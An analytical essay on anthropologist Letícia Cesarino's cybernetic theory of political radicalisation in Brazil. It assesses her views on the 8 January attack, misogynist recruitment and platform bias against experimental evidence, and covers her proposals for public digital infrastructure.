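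On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília. Cesarino reads this as the climax of the process and as a runaway. She distinguishes algorithms, followers and influencers, and thinks influencers have a good practical sense, perhaps unconscious, of how to steer a crowd indirectly. In her account, Bolsonaro spent years advancing and retreating to see how far he could go. In the end the leaders withdrew, knowing that the commanders of the army and air force would not join a coup, and the crowd made an all-or-nothing attempt.

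Overlapping waves do not amount to a runaway, though, because a runaway has to grow. The idea of a "plateau", which Cesarino uses in another article, seems to fit them better. She writes there that Bolsonaro's movement swung between "moderate" populism and "radical" extremism, which kept the system on a plateau of antagonism. Bateson had used the word for tension that stays high without reaching a climax. The waves could be the plateau, and only the last weeks the runaway. Weekly message counts would help to show whether this is right, but she gave none in the interview. A wave may also end for reasons unrelated to feedback. The lower house of Congress rejected a constitutional amendment on printed votes in August 2021, which must have given people much less reason to demand them.

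Ranking algorithms are hard to study on Telegram because its groups and channels show messages in the order they arrive. Cesarino replies that people in messaging apps are still dealing with algorithms. That is true of the videos and posts they bring in from elsewhere, but data from the app cannot show how people first came across them.

She finds support for her timeline in the criminal case against Bolsonaro. Paulo Gonet, the prosecutor-general, charged him and some of his former ministers over an attempted coup, and the Supreme Court opened criminal proceedings in March 2025. Cesarino says the charges matched what her team had observed as events unfolded. In both accounts, the campaign against the voting machines began in early 2021, about a year and a half before the election, and culminated on 8 January.

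The match makes her chronology more credible, but it does not test her mechanism. Bolsonaro attacked the machines in public, so prosecutors and anthropologists would probably have arrived at similar dates whatever was driving events. The two explanations also differ on control, which is the point that matters most to the theory. Gonet alleged an organised attempt to take power, which requires people to control at least the attempt, while a runaway is a loss of control. Cesarino can reconcile them by saying that leaders built up the pressure and then let go. In that case, a runaway explains only the end of a two-year campaign, and ordinary political organisation could explain much of the rest.

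### Conspiracy theories, school attacks and misogyny

Cesarino developed the theory further in *New Media's Conspiratorial Affordances*, a 2024 chapter in *Populism and Conspiracy Theory*, edited by Butter, Hatzikidi, Jeitler and colleagues. In a conspiracy theory, nothing happens by accident, nothing is as it seems and everything is connected. Cesarino argues that this way of interpreting events and the logic of platforms' algorithms reinforce each other. Alternative medicine is an example of how this might work, since software that keeps placing two subjects side by side gives users a reason to suspect a link.

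Other chapters in the same book are a useful check on hers. Rodrigo Patto Sá Motta, a historian, traces anticommunist conspiracy myths in Brazil back to the "Cohen Plan" of 1937, so little of the content of Bolsonaro's "red menace" comes from platforms. Sebastian Herrmann, who studies American culture, argues that much recent conspiracy material appeals to people as a kind of game or as a database to explore. He gives fun a larger role than Cesarino does, since her explanation relies mainly on threat and crisis.

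*Algoritmos e radicalização*, a short commentary from 2025, extends the argument from elections to violence. Schismogenesis can end with a system dividing in two, as when a village splits or a couple divorces, and such a division need not be harmful. Cesarino thinks it becomes dangerous when it happens too fast. She suggests that the split happened first online and then spread offline, and she cites 8 January and the wave of attacks on Brazilian schools in 2022 and 2023 as symptoms. She analyses no specific data, as she states at the end. She also groups together very different events. A political gathering of thousands in a capital city may have little in common with an attack on a school, and almost everyone who uses the same platforms takes part in neither.

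Her second book on the subject, *Ecologias de crise: Uma teoria cibernética da radicalização* ("Ecologies of crisis: a cybernetic theory of radicalisation"), published by Ubu Editora in 2026, looks more closely at how individuals get drawn in. In 2025, the year before it came out, she was planning an essay on social life in crisis. She thinks social life in crisis follows its own rules, which theorists miss because they treat crisis as an exception. Sponchiato (2026), in *‘Ele entrou atirando em todo mundo’* ("He came in shooting at everyone"), presents the book to readers of the magazine *VEJA* as a broader, systemic way of looking at the radicalisation of young people, online and off.

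In *As pessoas podem não perceber o que está em jogo* ("People may not realise what is at stake"), an interview for the news site Catarinas, Cesarino told Gustafson (2026) that she wanted to treat radicalisation as a specific phenomenon with the same basic shape wherever it appears. The book traces how extremist communities with an online base capture people. Misogyny is an important means of recruitment, especially of boys, and she says it is becoming a foundation of every kind of radicalisation.

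Her 2021 article on experts suggests why this might attract a lonely teenager. Cesarino describes people who feel like outsiders joining a closed group and coming to believe they own a truth that others cannot see. Members often call this conversion the "red pill", after the film *The Matrix*, and the term is now everyday slang among adolescents who may not think of it as extremist. Cesarino described her evidence on the appeal to vulnerable people as anecdotal at the time. To show that misogyny draws boys in, and is not just common in the groups they end up in, a researcher would also have to study boys who saw the same material and lost interest.

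In the 2026 interview, Cesarino also argues that extremist ideas return to ordinary politics in milder versions and change it from within, which in the long run can push a democracy towards autocracy. Gustafson connects this with the 2026 elections, in which Bolsonaro's Liberal Party won 121 seats in the lower house and reached 28 of the 81 in the Senate. Those figures show that the party is strong, but not how its voters came to support it or whether they hold extremist views.

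### Praise and objections

Reviewers liked *O mundo do avesso*. Azevedo (2023) called it bold and innovative. Bezerra (2023) and Porfírio (2023), in *A explicação cibernética para pensar “o mundo do avesso” de Letícia Cesarino*, emphasised its cybernetic explanation. Domingues admired it most openly but warned that the theoretical first half is dense and that readers may need to reread passages. Cesarino anticipates this difficulty in the introduction, where she writes that anyone with interest and intuition should be able to follow the book if they are open to a different view of social processes.

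The abstraction makes the theory hard to read and, more seriously, hard to test. Cesarino is looking for a way of functioning that politics, science and other systems share across history, and concepts general enough to describe it will fit a great many cases. She argues in its defence that similar patterns keep appearing in very different countries and publics. That is a fair reason to take the theory seriously, but she has not said what pattern would count against it.

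She has a better answer to the charge that she overlooks causes outside platforms. Besides the economic changes in the article on experts, Cesarino (2021), in *Putting Ideas Back in Place?*, points to Brazil's post-colonial history and its long-standing gap between liberal ideals of equality and an unequal society. A researcher of work and poverty might still weigh these causes differently. Pinheiro-Machado (2025), in *Raiva, sonhos e insubordinação* ("Rage, dreams and insubordination"), draws on 25 years of research on economic insecurity. She argues that legitimate anger and a desire to get ahead, not only disinformation, move workers towards the far right. Online business offers these workers a way to move up, and conservative influencers dominate that field.

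Cesarino could accept most of that, since she also writes about insecure work and online entrepreneurship. The two differ more over how well people understand what is happening to them. For Cesarino, users feel free and spontaneous while circuits they cannot see shape what they do. Domingues found this one of the most worrying parts of the book. He noted that Cesarino doubts individuals can do much against the system's current direction, and what hope she has is in the system's ability to adapt.

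## What does she say about platforms, algorithms and what governments should do?

Cesarino doubts that individual users can do much to change platforms, so the task falls largely to governments. From 2023 to 2024 she was special adviser on human rights education and culture at Brazil's Ministry of Human Rights and Citizenship, in the government Lula formed after defeating Bolsonaro.

### At the ministry and in public

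The Ministério dos Direitos Humanos e da Cidadania's *Currículo*, a summary of her career, lists her as head of the advisory office, which dealt with national policy on human rights education. Researchers from Instituto Aurora (2025), which tracks such policies across Brazil, interviewed representatives of the office to find out where federal policy stood. Neither source shows what Cesarino herself decided or changed there.

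Her part in the ministry's working group on hate speech and extremism is easier to trace. The minister, Silvio Almeida, set up the group in February 2023, a few weeks after the attack on government buildings. The Ministério dos Direitos Humanos e da Cidadania's *Ata de Reunião* (2023), the minutes of the first meeting on 6 March, lists Cesarino under civil society and names two other people for the education and culture office, so she had probably not yet taken up her post. The group had met fifteen times by the end of June, and its members were unpaid. They included Isabela Kalil and Rosana Pinheiro-Machado, whose fieldwork on Bolsonaro's supporters Cesarino had used, and the YouTuber Felipe Neto.

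The group delivered its report, *Relatório de recomendações para o enfrentamento ao discurso de ódio* (Dunker, Diniz Rodrigues, Solano et al., 2023), in July. Its recommendations put human rights education, schools and media literacy first, followed by help for victims, research data and advice for journalists. The group also asked the Finnish embassy how Finland teaches media literacy. Cesarino is one of 28 authors from civil society, so the report is weak evidence of her own views.

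Its emphasis on education does agree with what she had said before. Centro Ruth Cardoso's *Desinformação nas redes sociais* (2021), a summary of a debate with her, proposes teaching digital literacy at school with help from the pupils, who know the internet better than their teachers. Cesarino said in the debate that market forces were dividing society into segments, and that society needed institutions that "force people to be together".

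IPIE, of which she was a member in 2023, lists her as a specialist in digital anthropology and in science and technology studies. She hopes to open a branch of the Bahia lab at UFSC, largely because students are keen on the subject. She told Fernández and Dalmolin that almost no university has digital anthropology in its curriculum. She also writes for the magazine *CartaCapital* and gives long interviews to news sites.

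### What algorithms copy from people

In her 2025 essay, Cesarino argues that algorithms make decisions on their own by imitating the layer of human cognition that people share with other animals. She takes this idea from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. The software that groups users for advertisers works with separate traits of behaviour rather than whole people. Cesarino thinks that such machines cannot capture people in their full complexity and tend to reduce them to the machines' own simpler level.

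"Imitating" is probably too strong a word, since software can predict a reflex without having one. But there is good evidence that feeds respond to reactions people would not endorse on reflection. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose with those the same users would have seen in a chronological feed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and users did not prefer the algorithm's choices.

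The same result fits her claim that the attention economy is indifferent to content, since a feed built only to hold people's attention will fill with anger if anger holds it longer.

Cesarino also describes platforms as spaces of parallel sovereignty, which govern social relations by a logic of war and attention that has nothing to do with democracy. She told Fernández and Dalmolin that, outside countries such as China and Russia, public authorities have almost no say over platforms except through court orders. Even these may fail, and she points out that the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes had to block Telegram and X before they would obey. Her example also shows how much power a state still has, since Brazilians lost access to X for more than a month in 2024 and got it back once the company had complied. She leaves out the European Union, whose Digital Services Act allows the European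 Commission to fine the largest platforms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

### Are platforms right-wing?

People often ask Cesarino why the right is so good at using the internet and the left so bad. She replies that the right is swimming with the current. She says platforms make life easier for the right and also "are right-wing" themselves.

This seems to conflict with the idea that they are indifferent to content, but the summary of the 2021 debate suggests how both can be true. According to the summary, the speed of platforms and the way they segment users suit populist politics and, at the extreme, fascist politics, though this does not mean linear causation. Software that does not distinguish between parties can still favour whoever posts the most about threats and enemies.

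The advantage belongs to a style of politics, which the left can also adopt. In October 2022, between the two rounds of the presidential election, Cesarino discussed an example in an interview with Agência Pública, republished by Brasil de Fato. Bolsonaro's opponents had spread material linking him to Freemasonry, which disturbed many evangelicals, and for once the left set the agenda online. She judged the offensive fairly successful and defended it, arguing that Freemasons are not a vulnerable group. But she wanted Lula's official campaign to avoid such tactics, and warned that people who join such fights tend to get dragged into the rubbish.

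By 2025 she was giving two further reasons for calling platforms right-wing. One is their origin in Cold War military research, which she calls a kind of original sin. This argument is weak, because the early web had much the same origins, and Cesarino herself told Agência Pública that the early web was very different from today's platforms. Her other reason is the owners' politics. Her claim is easier to assess if we separate three things she does not distinguish: what feeds promote, whether this changes opinions, and what the owners want.

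Whether feeds promote right-wing content depends on the platform. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared the algorithmic feed with a control group of nearly two million accounts that the company had kept on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries they studied, which did not include Brazil, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. They found no evidence that it favoured extreme parties over moderate ones, which gives little support to the theory that feeds radicalise users.

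In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran 323 experiments with dummy accounts. Accounts that had watched Republican videos received about 11.8 per cent more recommendations from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. But Ibrahim and other colleagues audited YouTube in 2023 and found that its recommendations in the United States leaned left, even for accounts with no viewing history.

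The best evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, but did not change which party they identified with. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media, which is close to Cesarino's account of a centre losing influence.

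Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists it had led them to. This may help explain why Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, found no significant effect on polarisation when they moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. They could only observe what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed they have already used for years.

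Tiago Ventura and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in Brazil on WhatsApp, the source of most of Cesarino's material on 2018. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, they report having users avoid images, audio and video on the app for three weeks before the 2022 election. These users encountered fewer false rumours, but the researchers found no significant change in how well they told true stories from false ones or in how polarised they were. Three weeks is a short time to undo years of messages, so the experiment does not rule out a slower effect.

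Cesarino told Fernández and Dalmolin that technology executives had attended Donald Trump's second inauguration or given him money. She also pointed to a January 2025 video in which Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's third-party fact-checking programme. In her view, the industry was always on the right and no longer had to pretend otherwise. The same events would also fit companies that try to please whoever is in power. And a platform's algorithm need not favour the politics of its owner. Huszár's team found that Twitter's algorithm favoured the right before Elon Musk bought the company, under managers who later banned Trump.

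There is fairly good evidence that X and TikTok favoured the right in the United States at particular times, and that X's feed changed some opinions. But Cesarino's claim is about platforms in general, and the YouTube audit shows that it is too broad.

### From slower algorithms to public infrastructure

In 2022 Cesarino thought reform could achieve a lot. She told Agência Pública that programmers could have built algorithms that connected people at random or with others unlike themselves. She thought slower algorithms alone would solve most of the problems, because speed encourages conspiratorial thinking and leaves people little time to weigh things up or see another person's view. All the platforms would have to slow down together, and since no company wants to be the only slow one, the rules would have to come from outside the industry.

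Three years later she told Fernández and Dalmolin that regulation was "perhaps" no longer enough. The alliance between Trump and the technology companies had changed her assessment, since governments find it harder to make a company obey when it has the US government's support. Her 2025 essay gives a second reason, which does not depend on who is president. She argues that the infrastructure itself drives radicalisation, so people need to replace it, not just regulate it.

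She uses "digital sovereignty" to mean that countries and democratic forces would cooperate to build their own digital infrastructure, which would be accountable to the public and would not fund itself by selling attention. In the essay she says people should build it "collectively and democratically", so that machines bring out the best in humans rather than the worst. She does not say who would pay for it, or why users would leave the networks where their friends already are.

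Brazil has one public digital system that almost everyone uses. Its central bank launched Pix, an instant payment service, in 2020 and required the larger banks to offer it. A public social network would be harder to establish because it would have to compete for people's time. If it refused to exploit anger and alarm, it might lose to private networks that did.

### The risk of state control

The main objection to her proposal is that it could give the state power over what people say. She invited this objection when she described the new infrastructure to Fernández and Dalmolin and spoke of public authorities "supervising society". The context suggests that she meant supervising the infrastructure, but a critic could fairly ask her to be clearer. Others in Brazil have gone further. Daniel Cara, a professor at the University of São Paulo, argued in Brasil de Fato's *Brasil precisa levar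 a sério o debate sobre soberania digital* (2026) that China's model would make it possible to regulate platforms. Cesarino mentions China only as a country that controls its internet more tightly, and does not recommend its model.

If the Brazilian state had owned a large social network in 2019, Bolsonaro's government might have chosen the people who ran it. Cesarino has particular reason to worry about this danger, because she warned in 2022 that he would use a second term to hollow out institutions gradually, as Viktor Orbán had done in Hungary.

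ARTIGO 19 (2026), which campaigns for freedom of expression, nevertheless calls on the state to confront hate speech and deliberate disinformation. It also wants strict guarantees for any restriction, and liability that applies after publication, to guard against censorship in advance. Dunker and colleagues, from Cesarino's working group, cite the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows limits on expression only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for purposes such as protecting other people's rights. Whether a hate speech law meets this test depends largely on how narrowly it defines hate speech.

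Cesarino does not answer the objection at length, but the summary of the 2021 debate contains parts of an answer. It acknowledges that legal definitions of disinformation can open the way to censorship. It also repeats the American technology critic Aza Raskin's saying that freedom of speech is not freedom of reach, meaning that people may post what they like but have no right to have software push it to millions. A government can still silence critics almost as well by deciding what spreads as by deleting posts.

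Her 2022 proposal to slow algorithms down is a better answer than anything she says about sovereignty, because a speed limit would apply to every post, whatever its politics, and officials would not have to judge what is true or hateful. Public infrastructure would need similar protection from whichever government is in power. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which includes representatives of government, business, civil society and universities, is a possible model. CGI.br's *Revista .br* (2026) reports that, after a public consultation, the committee proposed principles to support legislation on social media.

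### Generative AI

Cesarino's remarks on generative AI are brief. In her 2025 essay, she says that the spread of AI points to an internet that is more automated, toxic for children and adolescents, and full of scams. She also says that AI has not changed the industry's drive to maximise screen time, and that chatbots, like social networks, have technical biases that promote radicalisation.
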